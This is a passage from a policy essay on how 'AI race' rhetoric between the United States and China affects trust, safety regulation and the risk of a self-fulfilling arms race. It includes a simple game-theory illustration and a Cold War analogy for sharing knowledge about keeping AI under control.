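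Chinese state media also benefit. Global Times could present Amodei's slowdown plan as a Cold War playbook because he had written about widening America's lead. Such quotations make China look reasonable, even though Xinhua itself used race language when DeepSeek did well. Chinese model developers bear much of the harm, because American controls and Chinese suspicion of Nvidia both leave them with fewer chips.

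Nvidia may recover some of its losses by selling chips to governments that fear dependence on either superpower, even though the chips are American. It coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and it sells the chips for that infrastructure. The European Commission, for example, plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each.

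### The alleged harms

Much of the evidence that race language creates mistrust is anecdotal. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026 conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists at a panel where he called for international cooperation on AI.

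Governments have also excluded Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes, and the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. These decisions probably do more damage than speeches, but governments could have made them without mentioning a race. Mistrust hasn't prevented all cooperation, since the US and Chinese governments took steps in 2026 toward a hotline for AI incidents.

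The effect on safety could be more serious. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would leave less time to make AI safe, divert money and researchers from safety work, and encourage secrecy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI as an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that companies also use the race to avoid safety scrutiny of military AI.

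So far, race language has had mixed success against domestic rules. It helped delay a voluntary testing order by twelve days, but it did not get a ban on state AI laws through the Senate. Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment is more worrying, because he can carry it out without Congress.

This harm may be limited. If American companies are really racing each other, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, they would keep racing even if everyone stopped talking about China. Dropping the race language would not slow them down by itself, but it would remove one of their arguments against rules that might.

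The most disputed harm is that race language could cause the race it describes. A Cambridge essay collection, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warns that the arms-race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. One contributor, Verity Harding, was DeepMind's first global head of policy.

Whether that can happen depends on what each government wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing values mutual restraint at 10 points, racing alone at 8, a race between both countries at 5, and holding back while America races at 0. Beijing then does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that America will also hold back is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If American speeches lower its estimate from 80 percent to 60, Beijing will start racing, even though both countries would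 have been better off if neither had raced.

But if racing alone is worth 12 points to Beijing, it will race whatever it expects America to do, and speeches will make no difference. People who call the race unavoidable are assuming something like this, while those who call it self-fulfilling are assuming something like the first case.

Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric influences China's posture. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* found that confrontational American statements about the wider rivalry predicted a harder Chinese posture later, though American actions may have caused both. Beijing can also see American export controls and data centers, which are stronger signals than a chief executive's testimony. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that export controls could have a "snowball effect," with a cornered China looking for leverage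 elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. If they are right, governments have a reason to compete whether or not executives talk about China. Hochberg has founded four semiconductor companies, so he may also stand to gain from race language, but that would not make the argument wrong.

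Few critics of race language think the rivalry itself is invented. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real, but thinks Washington is building its strategy on an incomplete understanding. These critics object to the claim that both countries are racing toward a single prize. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it believed that claim either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips.

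The reply also doesn't show that cooperation must wait until the rivalry ends. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, because nobody benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Although the United States was in a real arms race with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, it preferred that Soviet weapons be secure and gave the Soviets information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.
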